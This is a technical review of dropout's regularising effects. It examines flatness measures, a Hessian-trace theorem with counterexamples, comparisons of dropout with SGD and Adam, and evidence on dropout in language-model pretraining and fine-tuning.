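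The trace is the same for one direction of curvature 100 as for a hundred directions of curvature 1. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the solution, and it changes when a unit's input and output weights are rescaled against each other.

In their paper on dropout's dynamics, Zhang and colleagues use interval flatness, which is the width, along a direction $v$, of the interval around the solution in which the training loss stays below twice its value at the solution. If the loss along $v$ is a parabola with curvature $h$ and minimum $R_0$, the width is $2\sqrt{2R_0/h}$. It therefore depends on both the curvature and how well the network fits the training data. If two solutions have equal curvature but training losses of 0.01 and 0.0001, the second looks ten times sharper by this measure.

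### Flatter curves and higher accuracy

Zhang and Xu plotted the loss along a random direction for four networks, each trained with and without dropout. The dropout curve was flatter every time, and test accuracy was higher.

| Network | Training data | Optimiser | With dropout | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | MNIST | Adam | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| VGG-9 | 2,048 CIFAR-10 images | Full-batch GD with momentum, 300 steps | 60.6% | 59.2% |
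| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, all 50,000 images | Full-batch GD, 1,200 steps | 54.7% | 34.1% |
| Small Transformer | 2,048 sentence pairs from Multi30k (English–German) | Full-batch Adam, 10,000 steps | 49.3% | 34.7% |

The two large gains come from unusual training. With full batches, an epoch is a single step, so the ResNet-20 took only 1,200 steps, which SGD with batches of 128 takes in about three epochs. Both ResNet results are far below what SGD normally achieves on CIFAR-100. Novack and colleagues' ResNet-18, a much larger network, reached 71% with small batches and no dropout. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, switching from SGD to full-batch GD with the same settings lowered accuracy by 20 points, as much as dropout raises it here. The ResNet row therefore shows that dropout helps a badly trained network a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how much dropout would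 add to SGD.

The flatness evidence for the ResNet is also narrow because Zhang and Xu considered only the weights of one convolutional layer. Neither the ResNet nor the Transformer reached zero training error with dropout, so these two comparisons are not between interpolating solutions. Each accuracy is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs. This omission matters most for the gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 points.

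Zhang and Xu also compared the flatness of solutions trained with $R_1$ and with $R_2$, using the four altered losses from their test on 1,000 digits. They plotted the loss $R_S$ along the straight line between pairs of trained networks. The loss rose more slowly around the solutions trained with $R_1$ than around those trained with $R_2$. It stayed near zero between the two solutions meant to isolate $R_1$, and also between the two meant to isolate $R_2$.

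This supports the claim that the penalty matters more for flatness than the learning-rate correction does, at least on this small problem. But the line covers only one direction, and it measures distance in raw weight units, so rescaling the weights changes the result. One of the two "$R_2$" runs tests mask noise, so its sharper solution is evidence about the noise rather than about $R_2$.

### Theorem 2

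Zhang and Xu use their Theorem 2 to argue theoretically that the penalty causes flatness. They state that if a two-layer ReLU network starts at an interpolating solution where the gradient of $R_1$ is not zero, and follows the gradient flow of $R_S+R_1$, then the trace of the Hessian of $R_S$ falls at first.

To prove it, let $A_r$ be the set of training examples on which unit $r$ is active. The trace is

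$$\operatorname{Tr}H=\frac1n\sum_r\sum_{i\in A_r}\Bigl[(w_r^\top x_i)^2+a_r^2\|x_i\|^2\Bigr].$$

At an interpolating solution $\nabla R_S=0$, so at first only the penalty moves the weights. With $S_r=\sum_{i\in A_r}(w_r^\top x_i)^2$ and $u_r=\sum_{i\in A_r}(w_r^\top x_i)\,x_i$, they move at the rates

$$\dot a_r=-\frac{1-p}{np}\,a_rS_r,\qquad \dot w_r=-\frac{1-p}{np}\,a_r^2u_r.$$

The chain rule then gives

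$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{Tr}H=-\frac{2(1-p)}{n^2p}\sum_ra_r^2\Bigl(\|u_r\|^2+S_r\sum_{i\in A_r}\|x_i\|^2\Bigr).$$

No term in the sum is negative. Because the gradient of $R_1$ is not zero, at least one unit has $a_r\neq0$ and $S_r>0$, and its term is positive, so the trace falls. The argument needs every example to lie off the corners of the ReLU units, so that the sets $A_r$ stay the same for a short time. (The proof in the paper loses a factor of 2 in the speed of the weights, which doesn't affect the sign.)

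### How far the trace falls

The theorem gives only the direction of the first movement. For example, one active ReLU unit with output weight $a=4$, input weight $w=0.5$, input 1, target 2 and $p=0.9$ fits the target exactly and has a trace of $a^2+w^2=16.25$. The trace starts to fall at about 1.8 per unit of time. At that rate, it would reach 4, the lowest value possible for this output, in about seven units.

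Instead, it stops almost immediately. Both $R_S$ and $R_1$ depend on the weights only through the product $aw$, so their gradient flow conserves $a^2-w^2$, which is 15.75 here. The average dropout loss $L$ is smallest at $aw=1.8$, and with both conditions in force

$$a^2+w^2=\sqrt{15.75^2+4\cdot1.8^2}\approx16.16.$$

A balanced solution with the same output, $a=w=\sqrt{1.8}$, has a trace of 3.6. The flow can't reach it, and $R_1$ doesn't favour it because the penalty is the same for both solutions.

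The trace can even end higher than it began. This happens if we add a second unit with tiny, equal weights and start the first at $a=4$ and $w=0.25$, with a target of 1. The trace starts at 16.06 and dips slightly, as the theorem requires. But the penalty is lower when the units contribute equally, so the second unit grows until both contribute 0.47, and the trace ends at 16.91.

When large contributions cancel, however, the penalty can flatten a network considerably. Suppose two units initially contribute 3 and −2 to a target of 1, and each has input and output weights of equal size. Under the flow on $L$ at $p=0.9$, the trace falls from 10 to 1.8. How much the penalty lowers the trace therefore depends on how large the cancelling contributions are initially and how evenly each unit's initial weight is divided between the layers.

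*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) gives a similar example with two weight vectors $y$ and $z$, which fit perfectly when $y^\top z=1$. The trace is $\|y\|^2+\|z\|^2$, and among perfect fits it is smallest when $y=z$. Gradient descent leaves the trace almost unchanged. A method that averages the loss over random shifts of all the weights lowers the trace but fits less well. Averaging over these shifts penalises the trace directly, whereas dropout multiplies weights by random factors.

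### What the penalty does control

Dropout in the last hidden layer has the same effect on the prediction as randomly multiplying each unit's output weights by 0 or $1/p$. So $R_1$ measures flatness, because it is the average rise in training loss when every output weight changes at random in proportion to its size. If ordinary training reaches $R_S=0$ and dropout training reaches an average loss $L$ at least as low as the ordinary solution's, the dropout solution must be at least as flat on this measure.

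The penalty also limits the trace once rescaling is taken out. Let $s_r$ be the root mean square activation of unit $r$ on the training set, and let $b_r^2=\frac1n\sum_{i\in A_r}\|x_i\|^2$. Multiplying the unit's input weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its output weight by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged and makes the unit's share of the trace $\alpha^2s_r^2+a_r^2b_r^2/\alpha^2$. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for every unit gives the smallest trace that rescaling can produce,

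$$2\sum_r|a_r|\,s_r\,b_r.$$

Apart from the factors $2b_r$, the adjusted trace is the sum that the penalty controls in Arora and colleagues' generalisation bound. It falls from 4 to 3.6 in the one-unit example, and from 2 to about 1.9 in the example where the raw trace rises. A version of Theorem 2 about the adjusted trace would therefore describe dropout better than one about the raw trace.

### Mask noise and curvature

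Gradient noise can also lead training to flat minima. If a step adds noise with covariance $\Sigma$ to the gradient, the noise raises the loss by about $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ on average. The rise is large when the noise points in directions of high curvature, which makes training less likely to stay in a sharp minimum.

Zhang and colleagues argue that mask noise does point that way. Under some simplifying assumptions, they write the Hessian of $L$ and the covariance of the noise as sums of the same two kinds of matrix, differing only in the weights. One kind comes from the gradient of the whole prediction, and the other from the gradients of the separate unit contributions.

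They then tested the claim on a fully connected network trained on 10,000 MNIST images. They compared $\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ with its value for isotropic noise, which has the same total variance spread equally over all $D$ parameters:

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H\bar\Sigma),\qquad\bar\Sigma=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}{D}\,I.$$

The value for mask noise was much larger throughout training at several learning rates and drop rates. Only some of the parameters were used, to save computation.

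Isotropic noise is a weak control, though. Suppose one direction out of 1,000 has curvature 10 and the rest have none. Noise of variance 1 along the curved direction gives a trace of 10, while isotropic noise with the same total variance gives 0.01. Any noise made from the network's own gradients will tend to favour directions that affect the predictions, which are the directions with curvature. Minibatch noise of the same total size would be a more demanding control.

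Zhang and colleagues checked the relation in two other ways, on networks with almost perfect training accuracy. They either froze the weights and sampled 3,000 dropout gradients or recorded the weights over 3,000 consecutive steps, then found the main directions of variation. Interval flatness was smaller in directions with larger variance, roughly following a power law. In a similar test with 1,000 samples, the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian grew with the corresponding eigenvalue. They report the same pattern for a ResNet-20 and a Transformer.

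Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD also has both of these properties, so dropout and SGD share the alignment of noise with curvature. This alignment also doesn't show that the noise causes the flatness, because none of these tests changes the noise while keeping the average loss fixed.

Noise can, however, do something that the penalty can't. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that SGD noise drives layers towards balance when rescaling them leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient descent conserves the difference $u^2-w^2$ between the squared weights of two layers, while SGD shrinks it. The same thing happens under dropout. Give each unit in the earlier two-unit example ($p=0.5$, target 1) an output weight $a$ and an input weight $w$. If $g$ is the derivative of the dropout loss with respect to the unit's contribution, one step gives

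$$a_{\text{new}}^2-w_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\varepsilon^2g^2)\,(a^2-w^2).$$

At the minimum of $L$, $g^2$ averages $\tfrac29$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the imbalance therefore falls to 37% of its starting value in about 45,000 steps, which is slow. The balancing also depends on noise, so under SGD it stops once the network fits the data exactly. In the one-unit example, it also stops under dropout. At $aw=1.8$ and $p=0.9$, the unit predicts exactly 2 whenever it is kept, so there is no noise and the trace stays near 16.16.

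### Does flatness lead to good generalisation?

The oldest objection to flatness as an explanation for generalisation is based on rescaling. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling can make a network that generalises well arbitrarily sharp without changing its function. Newer counterexamples don't depend on rescaling.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct solutions that are extremely flat and still overfit. They place $n$ points evenly on an interval, give them arbitrary labels, which can be pure noise, and build a network that predicts every label with a margin $\gamma$. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then at most of order $(n^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows. This happens because the logistic loss has almost no curvature where predictions are confident.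 With squared loss and noisy labels, however, every interpolating network of this kind must be sharp. Qiao and Wang also prove that, under some further assumptions, flat solutions do generalise in the range of inputs where the network remains uncertain.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, a flat loss curve may mean only that the network's predictions are very confident. Zhang and Xu trained their Transformer using cross-entropy with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and so makes this explanation less likely.

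*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) gives a different counterexample, showing that flat minimisers can generalise poorly even on smooth convex problems. The result extends to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for flat solutions by minimising the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights.

Sharp solutions can also generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on different amounts of data, all measured on the loss of the smallest data set. It measures flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around each network, estimated from 500 random directions scaled to the weights. On the loss from 60 MNIST images, a network trained on only those images had a far larger low-loss region around it than one trained on all 60,000, but its test accuracy was about 67%, compared with 98% for the other network. In a modular arithmetic task, longer training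 barely changed the training loss, but the volume shrank while test accuracy rose sharply.

In the same experiments, the usual link held when the data stayed fixed, with small batches and SAM both leading to larger volumes and better accuracy. The counterexample rules out treating flatness as a general sign of a good solution, but it doesn't undermine Zhang and Xu's four comparisons, because dropout is normally compared with no dropout on the same data.

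### Attempts to repair the link

Three recent replies try to save the connection by changing what one measures or what one claims.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, also measure flatness by the trace, but make claims only about the flattest interpolating solutions. They study wide two-layer networks whose inputs are Gaussian and whose targets depend on only a few directions of the input. A network whose hidden units point away from those directions generalises badly. For ReLU units, they prove that the trace of such a network is at least about $\sqrt n$ times the minimum, even after the rescaling that makes it smallest. If the labels contain very little noise and a small network can represent the target closely, all the flattest solutions generalise.

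They also object that the convex counterexample uses artificial loss functions and inputs of zeros and ones. Their own theory has limits too. In experiments with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the flattest solution generalised in every case except a ReLU network whose target depended on a single direction.

Their condition for a solution to be flattest resembles what dropout favours. When every input weight vector is scaled to length 1, no output weight may be much larger than $1/m$, so no unit dominates. This is close to the even split that minimises $R_1$. But the theorem doesn't compare two solutions that are both far from the flattest, and nothing suggests that Zhang and Xu's networks reached the flattest ones.

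In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) replace the trace with a soft rank, $\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. A direction with curvature $h$ contributes $h/(h+\lambda)$, so the measure roughly counts the directions with curvature above $\lambda$, and how far above makes little difference. They show that the soft rank determines the expected gap between training and test loss on large samples for networks whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, under some assumptions about the networks' errors. The measure becomes unreliable when a network assigns very high probability to wrong predictions.

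Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, pair sharpness with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights or of the network's outputs. An earlier survey of more than 40 measures had combined the two into single scores, which agreed only weakly with how well networks generalised. Cheng and colleagues keep them separate and ask how often, of two networks, the one lower on both measures has the larger generalisation gap. This was rare across many settings for suitable pairs of measures, though some settings remained partly unexplained.

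Their sharpness measures change each weight in proportion to its size, and they found that the size of the changes mattered more than which summary of the Hessian they used. Measures that used large changes often worked where curvature at a point failed. This is encouraging for $R_1$, which also uses large changes in proportion to the weights, although they didn't test it.

The table applies these measures to the one-unit network at its exact fit and to a balanced network with the same output of 2.

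| Measure | $a=4,\ w=0.5$ | $a=w=\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 16.25 | 4 |
| Trace with each weight's curvature multiplied by its square, as in Cheng and colleagues | 8 | 8 |
| Soft rank at $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Loss after both weights grow by 10% | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Dropout penalty $R_1$ at $p=0.9$ | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The two networks make identical predictions on every input, and only the plain trace differs between them. A difference in trace between a dropout network and another network can therefore come entirely from how the weights are divided between layers, so a comparison should include at least one measure that rescaling doesn't change.

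Cheng and colleagues also distinguish a quantity that works as a regulariser from one that explains generalisation across many trained networks. Weight decay often improves accuracy, but weight size can be a poor guide to which of two networks generalises better. The same caution applies to dropout, because in Zhang and Xu's experiments flatness and accuracy improved together, but dropout also shrank the units' contributions and aligned their weights. No experiment changed flatness while holding the other effects fixed.

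## Comparing dropout with SGD on equal terms

Zhang and Xu present the dropout penalty as something SGD lacks. Their derivation supports this at small learning rates, but their experiments hardly test it, because few of them use SGD.

### What the experiments compared

Zhang and Xu give the optimiser for each experiment in an appendix.

| Experiment | Optimiser | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and flatness on 1,000 MNIST digits | Full-batch GD | Dropout, plain GD and the altered losses |
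| VGG-9 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Full-batch GD | Dropout with and without an added gradient penalty |
| Curve fitting and teacher–student tasks | Adam | With and without dropout |
| Effective ratio of a ResNet-18 | Adam, batches of 128 | With and without dropout |
| Loss curves of four networks | GD or Adam | With and without dropout |
| Full Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets | SGD, batches of 64 and 32 | Dropout with and without an added gradient penalty |
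| Small-batch control for condensation | Adam, batches of 2 | No dropout |

None of these experiments compares dropout with SGD without dropout. In the two that use SGD, every run has dropout. The small-batch control shows the fitted curve and the weights but no test accuracy. Zhang and Xu end their section on flatness by saying its experiments show the importance of $R_1$ "compared with SGD", but no run in that section uses SGD. Their "unlike SGD" claim therefore rests on the derivation and one control that used Adam.

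Full-batch GD is also an easy baseline to beat, as the ResNet-20 comparison showed. Dropout may improve full-batch training by adding regularisation that small batches would have provided anyway.

Other experiments do use unregularised SGD as the baseline. Wei and colleagues kept the batch size and learning rate fixed, and Chizat and colleagues used a network whose penalty is close to zero. Neither experiment shows whether dropout still helps as much when minibatch noise already regularises the network.

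### A fair test

A test that separates the effects would go as follows:

1. Train four groups of networks, with and without dropout and with small and large batches. Give the large-batch runs enough steps to converge, not just the same number of epochs.
2. In each group, tune the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time on validation data, with the same number of trials.
3. To vary mask noise alone, repeat the dropout runs with $k$ masks per example, for instance 4 and 32.
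4. To vary the penalty alone, remove dropout and train on $R_S+R_1$ at the strength that the keep probability dictates.
5. Repeat everything over several seeds and several sizes of training set.
6. Report test loss as well as accuracy, and at least two flatness measures, one of which rescaling doesn't change.

Separate tuning matters because dropout can change the best learning rate. A unit that survives a dropout step gets an update $1/p$ times as large, and a dropped unit gets none. Chizat and colleagues show why a wide network can tolerate these uneven updates. To second order, a step's harm to the loss has two parts. One depends on the combined change in the prediction, and the other on how sharply each unit's own output curves. Across many units, the random step lengths average out in the first part. They increase the second part, but it is usually much smaller. Individual units can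 therefore take steps that would be too long if all units took them at once.

The best weight decay also varies between models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), validation loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.5 for Llama-2 models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and at 1.0 for one with 4 billion. Stopping time needs the same care, because stopping gradient descent early acts like a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues recovered that penalty from trained models. If all four groups stop at the same epoch, they may get different amounts of this extra regularisation.

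*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) follows much of this procedure in a test on recorded speech commands. It tunes the learning rate separately for the runs without dropout, uses several seeds, and reports test results from the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

Step 3 also fixes a flaw in the basic design. With a separate mask for each example, larger batches reduce mask noise as well as minibatch noise. A batch of 128 with 32 masks per example averages over 4,096 masks per step, as many as a batch of 4,096 with one mask per example. At the same learning rate, these two settings have about the same mask noise but very different minibatch noise.

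In step 4, it helps to check the formula for $R_1$ first. The average dropout loss over a few thousand random masks, minus the loss without dropout, should equal $R_1$ at the same weights. If it doesn't, a gap in accuracy may come from the formula rather than the noise.

### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They stand for test accuracy after separate tuning.

| Invented example | Small batches | Large batches |
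|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 94% | 91% |
| Dropout | 95% | 94% |

Here dropout adds 3 points with large batches but only 1 with small ones. The difference of 2 points is the interaction. Small batches likewise add 3 points without dropout and 1 point with it, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. If the two gains added up, dropout with small batches would reach 97%.

Dropout adds 3 points when training uses large batches, but 1 point when it already uses small ones. Large-batch training with dropout and small-batch SGD without it both reach 94%, but the two methods are not interchangeable, because combining dropout with small batches does better than either.

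Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and that limit alone can create an interaction between dropout and batch size, so it helps to compare the share of errors dropout removes too. Dropout removes a third of the errors with large batches (9% to 6%) and a sixth with small ones (6% to 5%), so the interaction remains by this measure. The interaction wouldn't contradict Zhang and Xu's derivation, because two different mechanisms can prevent the same mistakes.

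The extra runs then separate the part of dropout's gain that comes from its penalty from the part that comes from mask noise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that small-batch training reaches 94.7% both with 32 masks and with the penalty alone. The penalty then accounts for 0.7 of the 1 point and mask noise for the other 0.3. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, five seeds per method give the 0.3-point difference a standard error of 0.19, which is too large to establish that mask noise helps. Eighteen seeds per method would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

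Dropout adds noise of its own, but it also changes how closely the gradients of different minibatches align. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence of this in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*. They trained a small vision Transformer, ViT-T, on ImageNet with and without dropout, and measured the angle between each minibatch gradient and the gradient of the full network on the whole training set. Dropout made this angle smaller for roughly the first 1,000 steps and larger afterwards. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced the error in direction by 13.6% with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and by 9.3% with SGD.

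### Where the formulas stop applying

With several dropout layers, the usual approximation to $R_1$ adds up one penalty per layer and leaves out the effect of two masks acting together. Suppose a contribution $c$ passes through two dropout layers in a row, so training multiplies it by two independent factors. For squared error, the exact penalty is $\frac{c^2}{2}\bigl(\frac{1}{p^2}-1\bigr)$, while the sum over layers gives $\frac{c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(1-p)}{p}$. The sum is about 5% too low at $p=0.9$ and a third too low at $p=0.5$.

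The penalty has no simple exact formula for cross-entropy, so averaging over many masks is a safer way to isolate it. Averaging needs no approximation, but it takes one extra pass through the network for each mask.

Batch normalisation makes SGD's regularisation more like dropout's. It rescales each unit's input using the mean and variance of the current minibatch, so the prediction for one example depends on which other examples are in the batch. The minibatch losses no longer average to the full-batch loss, so SGD acquires a penalty that depends on the batch size and remains as the learning rate goes to zero.

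Normalisation also causes trouble for dropout. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, analyse RMSNorm, which divides a vector of activations by its root mean square and is standard in current language models. Many implementations apply dropout just before it. Dropout keeps the average activation the same but raises the mean square, so the normaliser divides by a larger number in training than at test time. In a wide layer, the average signal during training is smaller than at test time by the factor

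$$\Bigl(1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\kappa\Bigr)^{-1/2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean square of the part that dropout acts on, divided by the mean square of the normaliser's whole input. At $\kappa=0.5$, the signal is 3% too small with $p=0.9$ and 18% too small with $p=0.5$. Applying dropout after the normaliser removes this error. A disappointing result for dropout in such a network may therefore come from where the dropout layer sits.

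### Adaptive optimisers

Most large models train with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. The learning-rate corrections for GD and SGD don't carry over. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the equivalent for Adam. While the gradients are large compared with the small constant that prevents division by zero, full-batch Adam behaves as if its loss were

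$$R_S+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Bigl(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\Bigr)\|\nabla R_S\|_1.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates of Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. At the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is $19-1999=-1980$, so the added term is $-990\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla R_S\|_1$. This has the opposite sign to GD's correction, so it favours regions with larger gradients, which Cattaneo and colleagues call anti-regularisation. Late in training, when the gradients are small compared with Adam's numerical stability constant, the correction becomes a penalty on the squared gradient.

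Several image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam had worse test accuracy where the formula predicts stronger anti-regularisation. Changing $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ also affects other aspects of training, so this supports the theory but doesn't prove that the correction is the cause.

Adam also breaks the separation between noise and loss, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's root mean square. Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.1. Without noise, Adam divides 0.1 by 0.1 and moves the weight by about $\varepsilon$ per step. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the root mean square to about 1, which shrinks the average step to about $0.1\,\varepsilon$. The ratio between these steps is the same at any learning rate, so under Adam minibatch noise and mask noise both change the average path even as $\varepsilon\to0$, by slowing some weights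 more than others. Zhang and Xu's contrast holds for SGD and GD, but many of their experiments, including the small-batch control, use Adam, for which it needs a new derivation.

### Why plentiful data makes dropout a cost

When a model sees each training example only once, every minibatch is a fresh sample from the same distribution as the test data. The average minibatch gradient is then the gradient of the expected test loss, and the penalty pulls the model away from the minimum of that loss.

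A model with a single weight $a$ shows how the balance changes. It predicts $a$ for every input, and the targets equal 1 plus noise of variance 1. Training on $n$ examples without dropout gives the mean target, whose squared distance from 1 averages $1/n$. Dropout on $a$ gives $p$ times that mean, because the penalty shrinks the prediction, and the average squared distance becomes

$$(1-p)^2+\frac{p^2}{n}.$$

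The first term is the bias from the penalty, which doesn't depend on $n$. The second is the sampling error, which the shrinkage reduces.

| Examples | Error without dropout | Error at $p=0.9$ | Best drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

Dropout helps with fewer than 19 examples but makes the error eleven times as large with 1,000. The best drop rate for $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

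Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in vision Transformers. They searched over drop rates for several amounts of ImageNet data and several model sizes, and the best rate fell to 0 with enough data or a small enough model. In their main experiments, standard dropout cut the accuracy of ViT-T from 73.9% to 67.9% and raised its training loss from 3.443 to 3.885. Using dropout only at the start of training gave an accuracy of 74.3% and a training loss of 3.394, both slightly better than without dropout. The penalty is gone by the end of such a run, so it no longer biases the solution.

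### Language models that see each text once

Mask noise also does harm when data are plentiful, because it makes each step less efficient and a model that goes through its data once has no later epochs in which to catch up. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* reports results consistent with this explanation for BERT, which fills in missing words, and for two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly and less stably than without dropout.

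Dropout during only the first 35% of training also did worse than none, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' result on images. The cause is unclear, because the language models saw new text throughout training while ViT-T saw the same images repeatedly, and the data and architectures also differed. The language-model runs also used the same optimiser settings for every drop rate. A fair test would retune them for each rate, which could remove some of the gap.

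A model that sees every text only once can still overfit in some ways. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter Transformer on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested it on longer ones. After a certain point, further training made its performance on long passages worse, and weight decay made this decline start earlier. Dropout applied after the normaliser reduced the problem. When they continued training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with dropout on passages of about 4,000 tokens, it could find a fact hidden in a text 64 times as long without error. The training text was plentiful but included nothing like the long test passages, so in that sense the model had too little data.

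### Repeated text, fine-tuning and small data sets

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes pretraining for several epochs as common because new high-quality text is running short. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that validation loss reaches its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rises, and that larger models reach the minimum sooner. Models trained past that point overfit, so a regulariser could help.

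Recent work on this problem mostly adds randomness to the input. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. The best validation loss was 4.015 at epoch 16. Replacing 15% of the input tokens at random lowered it to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Like dropout, this changes the average loss as well as adding noise, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

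*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tests BPE-dropout, which splits the same text into tokens differently each time and drops no units. In models that saw their data 16 times, switching it off for the second half of training raised the loss by 0.093 bits per byte of text. Switching it off for only the last fifth did less harm. Regularisation late in training therefore matters when data repeat, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse for a model too small to overfit. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed a schedule for dropout itself that fits both findings, in which the drop rate is zero in the first epoch and rises as the epochs repeat.

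Dropout remains common in fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller data set for a specific task. Even *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* uses it there, at drop rates of 0.1 and 0.15, because fine-tuning goes through the data two or three times. Much fine-tuning now uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how many weights are trained. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) applies LoRA to a 5.8-million-parameter model of brain recordings. A drop rate of 0.5 matched or improved accuracy, and the gains typically grew with the rank, as one would expect if dropout mainly prevents overfitting.

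*LoRA-Leak* (2025) measures memorisation more directly, through attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training set. Higher drop rates made the attacks less successful, and the models' performance stayed fairly stable even at a drop rate of 0.95. However, the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) warns that ordinary dropout may not be enough to stop LoRA from overfitting small or specialised data sets.

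Where dropout acts in the network also matters on small data sets. In experiments on images, speech and financial time series, Fernandez Sarmiento concentrated dropout in the layers near the input while keeping the average drop rate fixed. The gains over uniform dropout were most consistent in fully connected networks and smaller in Transformers.
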